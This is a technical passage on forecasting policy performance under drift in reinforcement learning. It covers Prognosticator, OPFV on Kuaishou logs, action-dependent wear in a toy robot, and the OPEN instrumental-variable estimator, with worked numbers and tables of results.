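| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Average | Forecast for episode 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the forecast | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | | |
| Steady policy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
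| Rising policy | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The rising policy performed worse in every past episode but still has the better forecast. No average of past performance can rank it first, however heavily it favors recent episodes, because an average has no negative weights and a policy that was behind in every episode will have the lower average. This is the main argument for Prognosticator over methods that only discard old data.

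Because of the negative weight, a lower score on the oldest data also raises the forecast. If the rising policy had scored 0.25 in episode 1 instead of 0.35, its forecast would be 0.80 instead of 0.75. This is a normal result of fitting a line to a single policy's scores. It becomes a hazard when an algorithm searches for the policy with the highest forecast, because the algorithm can choose a policy merely because it looks bad on the oldest data.

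Importance weighting makes such policies easy to find. A policy that never takes the action logged in episode 1 gets a weight of zero, so its estimate for that episode is zero, whatever it would have earned. The rising policy's forecast would then be 0.925. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues point out that such an episode carries little information about the policy and that leaving it out makes the forecast more robust. Their second version therefore fits the curve by weighted least squares, counting each episode in proportion to its importance weight. Episode 1 drops out, and if the other three count equally, the forecast returns to 0.75. This version is biased, but the bias disappears as the record grows.

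The weights always add up to one, so the unweighted version is still right on average when nothing drifts. Chandak and Theocharous's group conclude that there's little reason not to use it wherever drift is possible, but their conclusion leaves out the extra noise from fitting a trend. In this example, that noise gives the forecast six times the variance of a plain average.

### Three simulated tests

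Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues tried both versions on three simulated tasks:

- In a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved, the policy sets insulin doses. An episode is one day of 1,440 one-minute steps, and the patient's insulin sensitivity and glucose absorption swing between two known settings.
- A recommender chooses among five items whose rewards rise and fall in seasonal cycles.
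- An agent has at most 15 moves to reach a goal that slowly changes position.

"Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs" compares Prognosticator with two reactive methods. One keeps adjusting the policy to the newest episodes and discards the rest, and the other maximizes average performance over the whole record. The paper varies the speed of the drift in each task, starting from zero.

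Without drift, all the methods did about equally well on the recommender, with a slight edge for the one that averages over the whole record. As the drift became faster, both reactive methods got worse quickly, while both versions of Prognosticator held up much better on the recommender and the moving goal. On the diabetes task, insulin doses vary continuously, which makes importance weights very noisy, and the unweighted version did no better than the method that averages over the whole record. Only the weighted version did well at all speeds.

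These results show how Prognosticator performs with good settings. For every method and task, Chandak and Theocharous's group tried 2,000 combinations of settings and reported the best, using 30 trials each for the recommender and moving-goal tasks and 10 for diabetes. A company choosing a policy for a single upcoming August can't test settings on it this way first. The group also found Prognosticator especially sensitive to the setting that controls how random the policy stays. If the policy is too random, it adapts slowly. If it is nearly deterministic, it stops trying alternatives that may have improved, so the next round of importance weighting has little data on them.

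The method is supposed to follow trends, but the drift in the recommender and diabetes tasks was periodic. The method still worked because it fitted sums of cosine waves, which can change direction. A straight line performed poorly on the recommender task. The method's success therefore depended on choosing a curve that suited the drift, and its developers had designed the drift themselves.

Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues limit their claims to passive drift and to performance that changes smoothly. They also assume that random disturbances in one episode don't carry over to the next.

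### A statistical test before switching

Prognosticator returns the policy with the best forecast, even if that forecast is barely better than the current policy's and very uncertain. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues added a safeguard in the same year. The user picks a tolerable failure rate α, and the algorithm must return a policy that satisfies

$$\Pr\big(J_{k+\delta}(\pi_{\text{returned}})\ge J_{k+\delta}(\pi_{\text{current}})\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

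for an episode δ steps into the future. Returning the current policy always counts as success.

The algorithm splits the records into two parts. It uses the first part to choose a candidate, the policy whose forecast has the highest lower confidence bound. A policy with a very uncertain forecast therefore loses to one with a slightly lower but more certain forecast. The algorithm then tests only the chosen candidate on the second part. It uses separate records because the best of a thousand forecasts is usually partly lucky, and if the candidate were tested on the same records, that luck would count as evidence.

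The current policy's performance also drifts, so it needs a forecast too. The algorithm calculates a lower bound for the candidate's future performance and an upper bound for the current policy's, each with a failure rate of α/2, and switches only if the lower bound is above the upper one. Suppose the forecasts are 0.75 for the candidate and 0.70 for the current policy, each with a standard error of 0.02, and α is 0.05. If the errors are roughly normal, the candidate's lower bound is 0.711 and the current policy's upper bound is 0.739, so the algorithm doesn't switch. The candidate would have to be ahead by about 0.078. Testing the difference directly would require a lead of only about 0.047 if the two errors were independent, so the algorithm is more cautious than α requires.

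Chandak and Jordan's group compute the bounds with a *wild bootstrap*. It keeps the fitted curve, multiplies each point's distance from the curve by a random factor such as +1 or −1, fits a new curve to the altered points and records the new forecast. Repeating this many times shows how much the forecast would vary by chance. The method suits this problem because some episodes can be much noisier than others.

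The guarantee is relative to the current policy. In a stationary problem, if a new policy fails the test, the only loss is a missed improvement. Under drift, the current policy may itself be getting worse, and with a short record the algorithm will usually keep it anyway. The bounds also don't account for the possibility that the curve is of the wrong type. If July's trend breaks on 5 August, the stated failure rate no longer applies.

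### Forecasting the environment

*Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Ding and colleagues, 2023) forecasts the environment, whereas Prognosticator forecasts only a score. The method assumes that a few numbers describe all the drift and that the agent sees a noisy reading of them after each episode. An ARIMA model predicts the next reading. A set of neural networks, trained on all past episodes, then predicts what would follow each action under the forecast conditions, and the agent trains on these predictions until the next episode begins.

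How long to train is a separate decision, because the real environment keeps changing while the computer works. More training gives a better policy for the forecast conditions, but it leaves fewer observations to forecast from and requires forecasting further ahead. Lee and colleagues tried five amounts of training between episodes, from 38 to 190 update steps, and about 152 worked best.

They tested the system on three simulated bodies that learn to move, and multiplied the reward for moving forward by a number that drifted from episode to episode. In some runs the number followed a sine wave at one of five speeds, and in others one of two series from real data. The table gives average returns over the last ten episodes for the fastest wave and the two real-data series.

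| Body and drift | Prognosticator | Newest episodes only | All past episodes | Model without forecast | Model with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, fast wave | −0.23 | −0.42 | −0.27 | 0.10 | 2.81 |
| Swimmer, series A | 1.46 | 2.10 | 2.37 | −0.08 | 0.57 |
| Swimmer, series B | 1.79 | −0.72 | −1.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Half-Cheetah, fast wave | −84.73 | −85.42 | −87.02 | −20.50 | −20.52 |
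| Half-Cheetah, series A | −76.67 | −85.38 | −83.83 | −40.67 | 83.74 |
| Half-Cheetah, series B | −80.46 | −86.96 | −85.59 | −29.28 | 76.56 |
| Hopper, fast wave | 97.63 | 99.64 | 99.40 | 96.86 | 102.48 |
| Hopper, series A | 104.72 | 118.97 | 115.21 | 100.29 | 111.36 |
| Hopper, series B | 80.83 | 131.23 | 110.09 | 100.29 | 127.74 |

Across all five wave speeds, the model with a forecast had the highest return in 12 of 15 combinations of body and speed. With the real series, it came first in only two of six cases, both on the Half-Cheetah. Lee and colleagues state that outside the real series it consistently beat Prognosticator and the two reactive methods that don't use a model, but in their figures it was behind on the Hopper at the two slowest speeds.

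The column for the model without a forecast helps separate the effect of having a model from the effect of forecasting. On the Half-Cheetah with the fast wave, almost all of the advantage over Prognosticator comes from having a model, and the forecast adds nothing. With the real series, the forecast adds more than a hundred points on the Half-Cheetah. Prognosticator benefited little from its own forecasts here. Its return was close to that of the reactive methods on the Half-Cheetah, and it was the lowest of the five on the Hopper with series B.

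*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) presents a more recent variant for agents that learn entirely from old logs. It uses general-purpose time-series models, with no training on the series at hand, to predict the errors in an agent's observations, and corrects those observations before the agent acts. The method handles only passive drift, and only errors that add an unknown amount to the true reading.

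None of this transfers easily to Kuaishou, because nobody observes a number that describes the current taste of the app's users. Lee and colleagues' forecaster can't extrapolate until another method infers that number, though the log does record the date of every entry.

### Reweighting days of the same kind

Shimizu and colleagues use the dates to exploit recurrence. Their estimator, OPFV (Off-Policy Estimator for the Future Value), starts by sorting times into kinds, such as the seven days of the week. Let $\phi(t)$ be the kind to which time $t$ belongs. The expected reward of action $a$ for user $x$ at time $t$ then splits into two parts,

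$$q(x,t,a)=g(x,\phi(t),a)+h(x,t,a),$$

where $g$ is the part that all times of one kind share and $h$ is the remainder. This isn't an assumption, because $h$ can be anything. The assumption comes later, in hoping that $h$ is small or predictable.

For a future time $t'$, the estimate is

$$\hat J_{t'}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\{\frac{\mathbb 1[\phi(t_i)=\phi(t')]}{p(\phi(t'))}\,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i,t')}{\beta(a_i\mid x_i,t_i)}\Big(r_i-\hat f(x_i,t_i,a_i)\Big)+\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[\hat f(x_i,t',a)\big]\right\}.$$

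Here $\hat f$ is a model that predicts rewards from the user, the time and the action. The estimate is the model's prediction for the future time plus a reweighted correction from logged data. The method that Liu and Chandak's group tested on film ratings also adds such a correction to a model's prediction, a combination called *doubly robust*.

The first fraction is the new factor. Its numerator is 1 for logged views of the same kind as $t'$ and 0 for all others, and its denominator, $p(\phi(t'))$, is the share of the log that belongs to that kind. If the target is Sunday 16 August, and the training period has 31 days with equally many views each, five of them Sundays, the factor multiplies the weight of each Sunday view by 31/5 = 6.2 and that of every other view by 0. To learn a policy, Shimizu and colleagues apply the same weights to the direction of improvement and adjust the parameters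 as Prognosticator does.

If the data-collecting policy could have chosen every video the new policy might choose, and the log contains times of the right kind, the bias of the estimate is

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{\mathbb 1[\phi(t)=\phi(t')]}{p(\phi(t'))}\Big(\big\{q(x,t,a)-q(x,t',a)\big\}-\big\{\hat f(x,t,a)-\hat f(x,t',a)\big\}\Big)\right].$$

The shared part $g$ cancels in the first pair of braces, leaving the difference in reward between the logged Sundays and the future Sunday, minus the difference the model predicts.

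OPFV can anticipate patterns that recur, but it can't extend a decline, because it still averages over past Sundays. Suppose the Sunday watch ratio falls by 0.02 a week. The midpoint of the five training Sundays is 19 July, four weeks before the target, so without help from the model the estimate is 0.08 too high. In their simulations, Shimizu and colleagues used a random forest as the model, which predicts by averaging similar training examples. For a date after the log ends, it can at best repeat the latest level it has learned, that of 2 August. That is two weeks before the target, so the estimate would still be 0.04 too high.

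Sorting July's data also can't reveal effects specific to August, because the log has to contain periods similar to the target period. A log that starts on 5 July includes only four days of August, at the end, so it won't show whether users watch differently in the last weeks of the summer holidays.

### How finely to sort the past

Sorting times into more kinds reduces the bias because the times within each kind are more alike, but it leaves less data for each kind. Sorting by day of the week gives 120 hours of July's log for Sundays, while sorting by hour of the week gives 168 kinds with only four or five hours each.

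Shimizu and colleagues choose the sorting from the data. For each candidate, they estimate the variance directly and estimate the bias as the gap between the candidate's estimate and the estimate from the finest sorting available. They choose the candidate with the smallest sum of squared bias and variance. They considered eleven sortings for Kuaishou, including days of the week, weekday against weekend, hours of the day, and combinations of these. This procedure detects when a sorting lumps unlike times together, but it can't detect that July differs from August, because the estimate from the finest sorting also comes from July's data and shares that error.

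The first test of OPFV used 1,000 logged decisions from one year of artificial data to estimate performance in the next. Each year had eight seasons, and a parameter λ set how much of the reward depended on the season rather than the individual date. OPFV's estimates stayed close to the true performance throughout the second year, whereas Prognosticator's were far off in the first two seasons. When OPFV used more than eight seasons, its bias stopped falling but its variance kept growing.

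When λ was 0.2 or less, so that little of the change recurred, all the estimators did about equally well. Shimizu and colleagues conclude from this that there is no reason to keep using the older methods under drift. That holds for their artificial data, but a method that averages within seasons would do worse than a fitted line wherever performance declines steadily from year to year.

The artificial log also contained each season only once, so an analyst could not use it to check that the seasons repeat. OPFV succeeded because the simulation guaranteed that they do. Weekday patterns are easier to check in the Kuaishou log, which contains each weekday four or five times.

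In another test, they gave Prognosticator the seasons as inputs in place of its usual curve, which closed about half the gap in squared error between it and OPFV. Its bias became as low as OPFV's. The rest of the gap came from noise in Prognosticator's estimates, because it makes a separate estimate for each past period from that period's data alone. About half of OPFV's lead therefore came from using the calendar, which a forecasting method can also use.

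### The scores for August

The table lists the policies' scores on the August data, with the standard deviation over ten training runs. The last three columns show the separate estimates that Shimizu and colleagues averaged to get each score.

| How the policy was learned | Score | Spread over runs | Reward model | Importance weighting | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPFV, sorting chosen from the data | 1.67 | 0.63 | 1.68 | 1.64 | 1.67 |
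| OPFV, days of the week | 1.60 | 0.56 | 1.63 | 1.56 | 1.60 |
| Regression | 1.48 | 0.31 | 1.52 | 1.43 | 1.48 |
| Prognosticator | 1.39 | 0.59 | 1.36 | 1.38 | 1.42 |
| Doubly robust, no use of dates | 1.15 | 0.57 | 1.33 | 1.16 | 0.95 |
| Importance weighting, no use of dates | 1.02 | 0.70 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 0.85 |

Both versions of OPFV score higher than the existing methods on all three estimates. Shimizu and colleagues describe the scores as consistently much higher, but the size of the lead is much less certain than the order. If the runs are independent, the 0.19 gap between the best policy and the regression policy has a standard error of about 0.22, and the 0.28 lead over Prognosticator has a standard error of 0.27. Only the 0.65 lead over plain importance weighting, with a standard error of 0.30, is more than twice its standard error.

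The regression policy makes the benefit of either kind of anticipation harder to judge. Its model predicts watch ratios from users and videos as if July and August were the same, yet the policy beat Prognosticator on average, with about half the variation between runs. Some of the difference in scores probably comes from how noisy each learning method is, which has nothing to do with time. The fairest measure of what the calendar adds is the gap between OPFV with weekdays and the doubly robust method, because OPFV is that method with dates added. This gap is 0.45, with a standard error of about 0.25.

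The comparison also puts Prognosticator at a disadvantage. Shimizu and colleagues classify it as a method for abrupt drift that can't handle smooth drift, but its developers say it is for smooth drift, not abrupt drift. They warn against using it on series like this watch ratio, which jumps every Sunday and drops every Monday.

Nobody showed users any of these policies' recommendations. The August log records what people watched under Kuaishou's own system, and each score is another off-policy estimate made from that log. The three estimates agree on the leaders, but they could share an error because they all use the same log. The ten runs differ only in their random seeds, so they show how much luck in training affects the scores. They all cover the same August, and one month can't show how often weekday patterns carry over to the next.

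### When levels drift but rankings hold

The random policy's watch ratio peaks on Sundays, but that alone is not a reason to recommend different videos on Sundays. If every video gets 20 percent more watching on Sundays, the best video for each user stays the same. Predicting Sunday's watch ratio requires knowing about the peak, but picking videos doesn't unless their order also changes.

*Learning Deployable Causal Action Geometry under Temporal Non-Stationarity* (2026), by researchers at Peking University, Alibaba and elsewhere, builds a method on this difference. The paper first shows that a method that pools all periods can learn the wrong order when levels drift. Suppose video A always beats video B by 0.1, with ratios of 1.3 against 1.2 at weekends and 0.9 against 0.8 on weekdays. If the app showed A on weekdays four times out of five and B at weekends four times out of five, the pooled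 averages would be 0.98 for A and 1.12 for B, and a regression that ignores dates would recommend B. Importance weighting avoids this particular error if it uses the probabilities that applied at the time.

The proposed method compares each action with a reference action in the same period, which cancels anything that affected all outcomes equally. It then removes differences in how strongly each period responds, and uses only the remaining pattern across actions to predict the future. If future responses depart from that pattern by at most ξ, the chosen action falls short of the best one by at most 2ξ on the method's comparison scale. In a randomized trial on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, the method raised the total value of sales by 1.16 percent and the number of purchases by 1.70 percent. Unlike the KuaiRec scores, these small gains come from real customers in a real future period.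 The method's assumption is weaker than assuming a stable trend or a recurring level, but it rules out the case where the best action changes between July and August.

In that case, the July log may lack the necessary information, because the policy that collected it was designed to do well in July. Song, Russo and Pacchiano (2026), in *Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits*, change how an agent collects data. Most bandit algorithms try uncertain actions to find out which is best now. Theirs also takes into account what an action would reveal about which actions will be best later. Such a recommender might show a few users a back-to-school video in July, when its reward is low, because their reactions help predict what will work in late August. Song and colleagues prove that the method's regret is at most a small constant factor above the guarantee for Thompson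 sampling, a standard algorithm that acts on a random draw from its current beliefs. Their experiments use synthetic problems, where the agent's beliefs about how rewards change can be made accurate.

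## A robot that wears out its own motors

The methods for choosing an August policy assume that drift doesn't depend on what the agent does, just as Sunday comes whichever videos the app recommends. Chandak and colleagues open their paper on action-dependent drift with an example where the agent's actions do affect it. A robot has one task a day, which it can do walking or running. Walking earns a reward of 8. Running finishes the task sooner and earns 10, but it wears out the motors, and a worn robot is slower the next day whether it walks or runs. Each day of running therefore multiplies all later rewards by a factor slightly below one.

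The paper leaves the factor open. With a loss of 1 percent per day of running, the rewards develop like this:

| Day | Reward for running | Reward if the same robot walked that day | Total, always running | Total, always walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 8.00 | 10.0 | 8 |
| 10 | 9.14 | 7.31 | 95.6 | 80 |
| 24 | 7.94 | 6.35 | 214.3 | 192 |
| 48 | 6.24 | 4.99 | 382.7 | 384 |
| 100 | 3.70 | 2.96 | 634.0 | 800 |
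| 365 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 974.5 | 2,920 |

A robot that always runs earns less than 8 per day from day 24 on, and on day 48 its total falls below that of a robot that always walks. After a year, it has earned a third as much as the walking robot. Yet on any given day, running would earn the robot 25 percent more than walking, because wear lowers both rewards in the same proportion. A method built for passive drift attributes the decline to outside causes. Each morning it finds that both rewards have fallen but running still earns more, so it selects running, which makes the decline steeper.

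Knowing the cause doesn't help an evaluator who looks only a short way ahead. Over 30 days, running earns 260 and walking earns 240, so running looks better even with a perfect forecast for the month. The same is true a month later, because wear has reduced both totals by the same proportion. A developer who decides month by month will therefore keep choosing to run and ruin the robot, even though every forecast is correct. Over a year, the best plan is to walk until 23 days are left and then run, because before that point the wear from running would reduce later earnings by more than running adds.

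### A trend that belongs to another policy

Suppose the current policy runs on a random fifth of days, and the developer is considering one that runs on four fifths. On a new robot they would score 8.4 and 9.6. The current policy wears the robot by 0.2 percent a day on average, so after 100 logged days the new policy would start at 9.6 × 0.998¹⁰⁰ = 7.86.

Importance weighting estimates, correctly on average, how the new policy would have scored on each logged day. But the old policy was wearing out the robot during those days, so the estimates fall at the old policy's rate of wear, 0.2 percent a day. An analyst who extends that trend for another 100 days predicts a score of 6.43. The true score is 3.52, because the new policy wears the robot by 0.8 percent a day once it is running.

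The error can also go the other way. Chandak and colleagues note that if the robot mostly ran while the log was collected, the estimates for walking decline too. In this example, a robot that only walks does not wear out its motors, so an analyst who extrapolates that decline may reject walking, the one policy that would have stopped it.

A related error can occur within a single run. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) examines tests that replay a fixed record of human behavior and penalize a robot for each action that doesn't match it. In the paper's model, every mistake moves the surroundings further from the recorded ones and makes the next mistake more likely. If the chance of a mistake starts at 5 percent and rises by 5 percentage points with each one, the robot makes 3.3 mistakes on average over 30 steps. A replay that keeps resetting the surroundings to match the record would show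 an average of only 1.5. It would also miss that the robot fails at every step once it has made 19 mistakes.

### What has to stay fixed

To forecast the new policy's own slope, an evaluator needs to know how the environment responds to what the agent does. Chandak and colleagues let the environment in episode $i+1$, written $M_{i+1}$, depend on both $M_i$ and the agent's actions in $M_i$. To rule out arbitrary change, they assume a specific form of higher-order stationarity. For an environment $m$ in which policy π has performance $j$, and for any policy π′ that might be running in episode $i$,

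$$\Pr\big(J_{i+1}(\pi)=y \mid M_i=m;\,\pi'\big)=\Pr\big(J_{i+1}(\pi)=y \mid J_i(\pi)=j;\,\pi'\big).$$

The robot satisfies this. If always running would score 9 today, then tomorrow it will score 9 if the robot walked today and 8.91 if it ran. Today's score and today's choice are enough to calculate tomorrow's score, without knowing anything about motors. Passive drift is the special case in which π′ makes no difference, and a stationary environment is the case in which the score never changes.

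Besides a fixed rule of change, the equation requires the policy's performance to contain everything about the environment that matters for its future performance. One score often doesn't contain enough information. If performance follows a sine wave, for example, the same score can occur while performance is rising or falling, so that score alone doesn't determine the next one. Two consecutive scores do, because $\sin(i+1)=2\cos(1)\sin(i)-\sin(i-1)$ for every $i$. Chandak and colleagues therefore allow the rule to use several past scores.

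Chandak and colleagues give two reasons in their appendix against assuming that the hidden cause, such as friction in the motor, follows a regular path. Evaluators often can't infer a hidden quantity from logs collected under another policy, even in a stationary environment. And an evaluator who knew the future friction would still need a rule for converting it into performance. If both the path and the conversion are regular, performance usually changes regularly too, so the evaluator can assume that directly.

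### Correcting for yesterday's choices as well

Chandak and colleagues call their method OPEN, for off-policy evaluation for non-stationary domains. It starts with the usual estimate $\hat J_i(\pi)$ of what the evaluated policy would have scored in each logged episode. The log doesn't directly show how that score changes from one episode to the next when the evaluated policy is acting, so OPEN estimates this by using importance weights again.

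We can use two consecutive days of data from a new robot, logged under the policy that runs on a fifth of days, to evaluate the policy that runs on four fifths. Each logged run gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each logged walk gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

| Day 1 | Day 2 | Share of logged pairs | Reward on day 2 | Weight for day 2 only | Weight for both days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Run | 0.04 | 9.90 | 4 | 16 |
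| Run | Walk | 0.16 | 7.92 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Walk | Run | 0.16 | 10.00 | 4 | 1 |
| Walk | Walk | 0.64 | 8.00 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

Weighting the day 2 rewards by the day 2 choice alone gives an average of 9.581. This is 9.6 × 0.998, the new policy's score on a robot that the old policy used the day before. Weighting by both days' choices gives 9.523, or 9.6 × 0.992, the new policy's score on a robot that it also used the day before. The second weighting counts the pairs in which the robot ran on day 1 as often as they would occur under the new policy, so the average reflects the wear that policy would cause.

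In general, let $\rho_i$ be the full importance weight of episode $i$. The paper proves that

$$\mathbb E_\pi\big[J_{i+1}(\pi)\mid J_i(\pi)=j\big]=\mathbb E_\beta\big[\rho_i\,\hat J_{i+1}(\pi)\mid M_i=m\big].$$

The estimate $\hat J_{i+1}(\pi)$ corrects for the choices made in episode $i+1$, and $\rho_i$ corrects for the effect of earlier choices on the environment. An analyst can therefore learn the rule of change under π from episodes run under a different policy.

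When the evaluated policy collected the log, every weight equals one and the extra correction has no effect. The cause of the drift then doesn't matter: if a robot has been running on four fifths of days and losing 0.8 percent a day, and it continues in the same way, the forecast is the same whether the loss comes from running or from rust. Thomas and colleagues' marketing forecasts were of this kind. The cause matters when the developer switches to a policy with different effects. If the developer already knows that the drift is passive, Chandak and colleagues advise leaving out $\rho_i$, which avoids the noise it adds.

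### Regression on noisy scores

The obvious next step is to use these pairs to regress $\rho_i\hat J_{i+1}(\pi)$ on $\hat J_i(\pi)$, then use the fitted line to forecast performance in later episodes. In the simplest model, expected performance in the next episode is θ times present performance, and θ is 0.992 for the robot under the new policy.

The regression has a flaw that more data don't cure. Noise in the target averages out, but noise in the input biases the coefficient. Write each estimate as $\hat J_i=J_i+\eta_i$, where $\eta_i$ is noise. Least squares divides by the sum of the squared inputs, and squared noise never cancels. With a long enough log, Chandak and colleagues find, the fitted coefficient approaches

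$$\frac{\sum_i J_i^2}{\sum_i J_i^2+\sum_i \eta_i^2}\;\theta .$$

If the two sums are equal, the coefficient is half its true value. With θ = 0.992 the regression would give 0.496, and a policy that scores 8 today would have a forecast of 3.97 for tomorrow and 0.24 for the fifth day. (If the line also had a constant term, the noise would pull the forecast towards the past average, and the trend would mostly disappear.)

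Noise on this scale is normal for importance weighting. With a new robot, the estimate for a single day is either 4 × 10 = 40 or 0.25 × 8 = 2, while the true value is 9.6. The noise variance is 231 and the squared signal is 92, so the formula gives a coefficient of about 0.28.

The derivation assumes that the noise in the input and the noise in the target are uncorrelated. That isn't quite true here, because both contain the weight $\rho_i$, so a large overestimate of the input tends to come with a large target. In this small example the shared weight offsets most of the bias, and with enough such logs the regression would converge to 0.953. That is still a predicted loss of 4.7 percent a day, compared with a real loss of 0.8 percent.

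OPEN removes the bias with an *instrumental variable*, a device from econometrics. It needs a quantity that moves with the true input but is uncorrelated with the noise in its estimate. Chandak and colleagues use the estimate from the episode before. It is informative about $J_i$, because performance rarely changes completely overnight, but its own noise comes from different random choices. They prove that it is uncorrelated with $\eta_i$ even though the agent's actions in one episode affect the next. OPEN predicts each score from the preceding estimate, and then regresses the targets on these predictions instead of on the raw scores. In the linear case without a constant, the two steps reduce to

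$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i \hat J_{i-1}(\pi)\,\rho_i\,\hat J_{i+1}(\pi)}{\sum_i \hat J_{i-1}(\pi)\,\hat J_i(\pi)} .$$

The denominator contains products of estimates from different days but no squares, so the noise averages out. For the robot, the ratio of the two expected values is exactly 0.992.

The remaining problem is variance, because the pairs with running on both days make up 4 percent of the log but two thirds of the weighted total. If the developer could restore the robot to new condition after each pair of days, the average of the doubly weighted rewards would need about 283,000 pairs to bring its standard error down to 0.058, the difference between the two figures that the analyst has to tell apart. OPEN therefore moves the weights from the targets to the squared errors of the regression. In this example, that means dividing the weighted total by the sum of the weights, and about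 575 pairs are enough.

Chandak and colleagues prove that both versions converge to the true θ for linear rules that use one past score. In practice, they found a single earlier estimate too weakly related to the present score, so their instrument combines the raw logged returns with a steadier weighted estimate from many earlier episodes. Their forecasting rule uses 400 past scores (the appendix also gives 300). The proofs don't cover this version. They also concern logs that grow without limit, whereas a motor that loses 0.2 percent of its performance a day has 14 percent left after 1,000 days, and the later entries contain little information.

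### Four simulated tests

The experiments use four tasks, and the developers could set the speed of drift in each one from zero upwards.

| Task | What changes | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Toy robot | Each run lowers later rewards | The agent |
| Mountain car | The engine weakens in proportion to the car's average speed in the previous episode | The agent |
| Type 1 diabetes simulator | The patient's insulin sensitivity and glucose absorption swing between two settings | Outside |
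| Air ambulances | Urgent calls become more and less frequent; an ambulance slows down the more it flies | Both |

Thomas and colleagues' car also lost acceleration, but on a fixed schedule, regardless of how hard it drove. In the ambulance task, which is the most elaborate, four helicopters serve 34 zones of a conflict region. Calls have three levels of priority, and the controller has to decide whether to send a helicopter at all, since a more urgent call may follow.

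In each trial, the data-collecting policy ran for 2,000 episodes, and the methods predicted the evaluated policy's performance over the next 200. To measure the true performance, Chandak and colleagues copied the simulated environment as it stood after those 2,000 episodes, which would be impossible with a real motor. They ran the evaluated policy in the copies and averaged its performance over 30 such runs. For the toy robot, the data-collecting policy mostly walked and the evaluated policy mostly ran. In the other tasks, the evaluated policy was nearly the best one for a stationary version of the task, and the data-collecting policy was an equal mixture of that policy and random choice.

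Chandak and colleagues compared OPEN with an importance-weighted average of all the data, the same average over the last 400 episodes, and the weighted version of Prognosticator. They ran 30 trials at each speed and plotted bias and mean squared error against speed. They discuss how the methods ranked but don't give numbers.

When nothing drifted, the average of all the data worked well, and on the tasks with purely passive drift it was the best method overall at speed zero. Its bias grew as the drift became faster. Prognosticator followed the changes better than the average did, but it was still well behind OPEN when the agent caused some or all of the drift. OPEN's squared error was less impressive than its bias, because fast drift sometimes made its estimates very noisy. (The bias curves themselves have no margin of error, since 30 trials together yield one estimate of bias.)

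In one run with the toy robot, the evaluated policy's performance fell slowly during the 2,000 logged episodes, because the robot mostly walked. It fell much faster once the new policy took over. OPEN predicted the faster fall from the log alone.

It is uncertain how much of OPEN's lead comes from its treatment of the agent's effects. OPEN also did better than Prognosticator on the diabetes task and on a version of the toy robot whose rewards fluctuate for outside reasons, where the extra weight has nothing to correct. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to the forecasting model. Prognosticator fitted five cosine terms to the record, and it extrapolated badly when it had too few terms to capture the trend or so many that it followed the noise. OPEN was much less sensitive to the number of past scores. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the lead comes from better extrapolation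 and how much from a better account of causes. Running OPEN without $\rho_i$ on the wearing robot would have separated the two, but that version is not among the four methods compared.

The diabetes result also suggests that the assumption doesn't have to hold exactly. The simulator turns the patient's settings into glucose levels through nonlinear equations, so no simple rule describes the policy's scores exactly, but OPEN's forecasts were still useful. The other three tasks suit the method better because the wear in them builds gradually and affects the score without delay.

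### Wear that doesn't show

Chandak and colleagues give their own counterexample, the industrial motor with the flat record, which violates the assumption about what performance reveals. A new motor and one that will fail tomorrow both score 10 today and have scored 10 on every earlier day, but their scores tomorrow will differ. No rule that uses only past scores can tell them apart, however many scores it uses. The simple model gives θ = 1 when fitted to the flat record.

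The rule of change may be fixed here. Perhaps each run removes the same amount of metal, and the motor breaks when a known amount is gone. A vibration sensor might detect the wear, but OPEN forecasts from scores and can't use such a reading. In the toy robot's case, every run affects the next day's reward, so OPEN can predict damage it can't observe. When a machine is designed to hold its output constant as it wears, an evaluator should expect a flat record of scores and give it little weight.

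A score that changes suddenly can still be predicted from its past if it jumps between a few levels in a regular order. Chandak and colleagues include this pattern among the cases their assumption covers.

### Intervals or drift

OPEN gives a single number for future performance, with no confidence interval. Its instrument can also be weak. When earlier estimates are hardly related to the present score, the denominator in the formula for $\hat\theta$ is close to zero, and small random variations in the data produce large errors. Chandak and colleagues say that using OPEN as it stands would be irresponsible where safety is at stake.

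They acknowledge that a practitioner whose environment drifts has to choose between older methods, whose intervals assume no drift, and a method that allows for drift but gives no measure of how far off it may be. In his doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Problems*, Chandak (2022) warns that assuming a fixed environment can lead to "false safety guarantees". The wild-bootstrap intervals that Chandak and Jordan's group developed for smooth passive drift are an intermediate option, but for the robot they would be as misleading as the others. They would surround the forecast of 6.43, and a longer log would narrow them around it while the true value remained 3.52.

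OPEN's estimate is therefore more useful for warning against a new policy than for approving one. If it predicts that the policy will accelerate the decline, the developer has a reason to hold back that none of the intervals would have provided. A favorable estimate doesn't justify going ahead, because its error is unknown.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended confidence intervals in several directions, but not to this case. Two of the new methods are model-based bootstraps, which estimate the environment's transition rules from the log, generate artificial logs from the estimate, and set the interval from the variation between those logs. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws every artificial episode from the same estimated environment, so it can't represent an environment that changes between episodes. *Model-based Bootstrap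 of Controlled Markov Chains* (Su, 2026) allows a single long history and a data-collecting policy that changes over time, both of which suit the robot. However, it still requires fixed transition rules, and its proofs rely on how often the history visits each state. Making the level of wear part of the state might satisfy the first condition, if wear could be measured, but a motor never returns to an earlier level of wear, so the visits to any one level stop accumulating.

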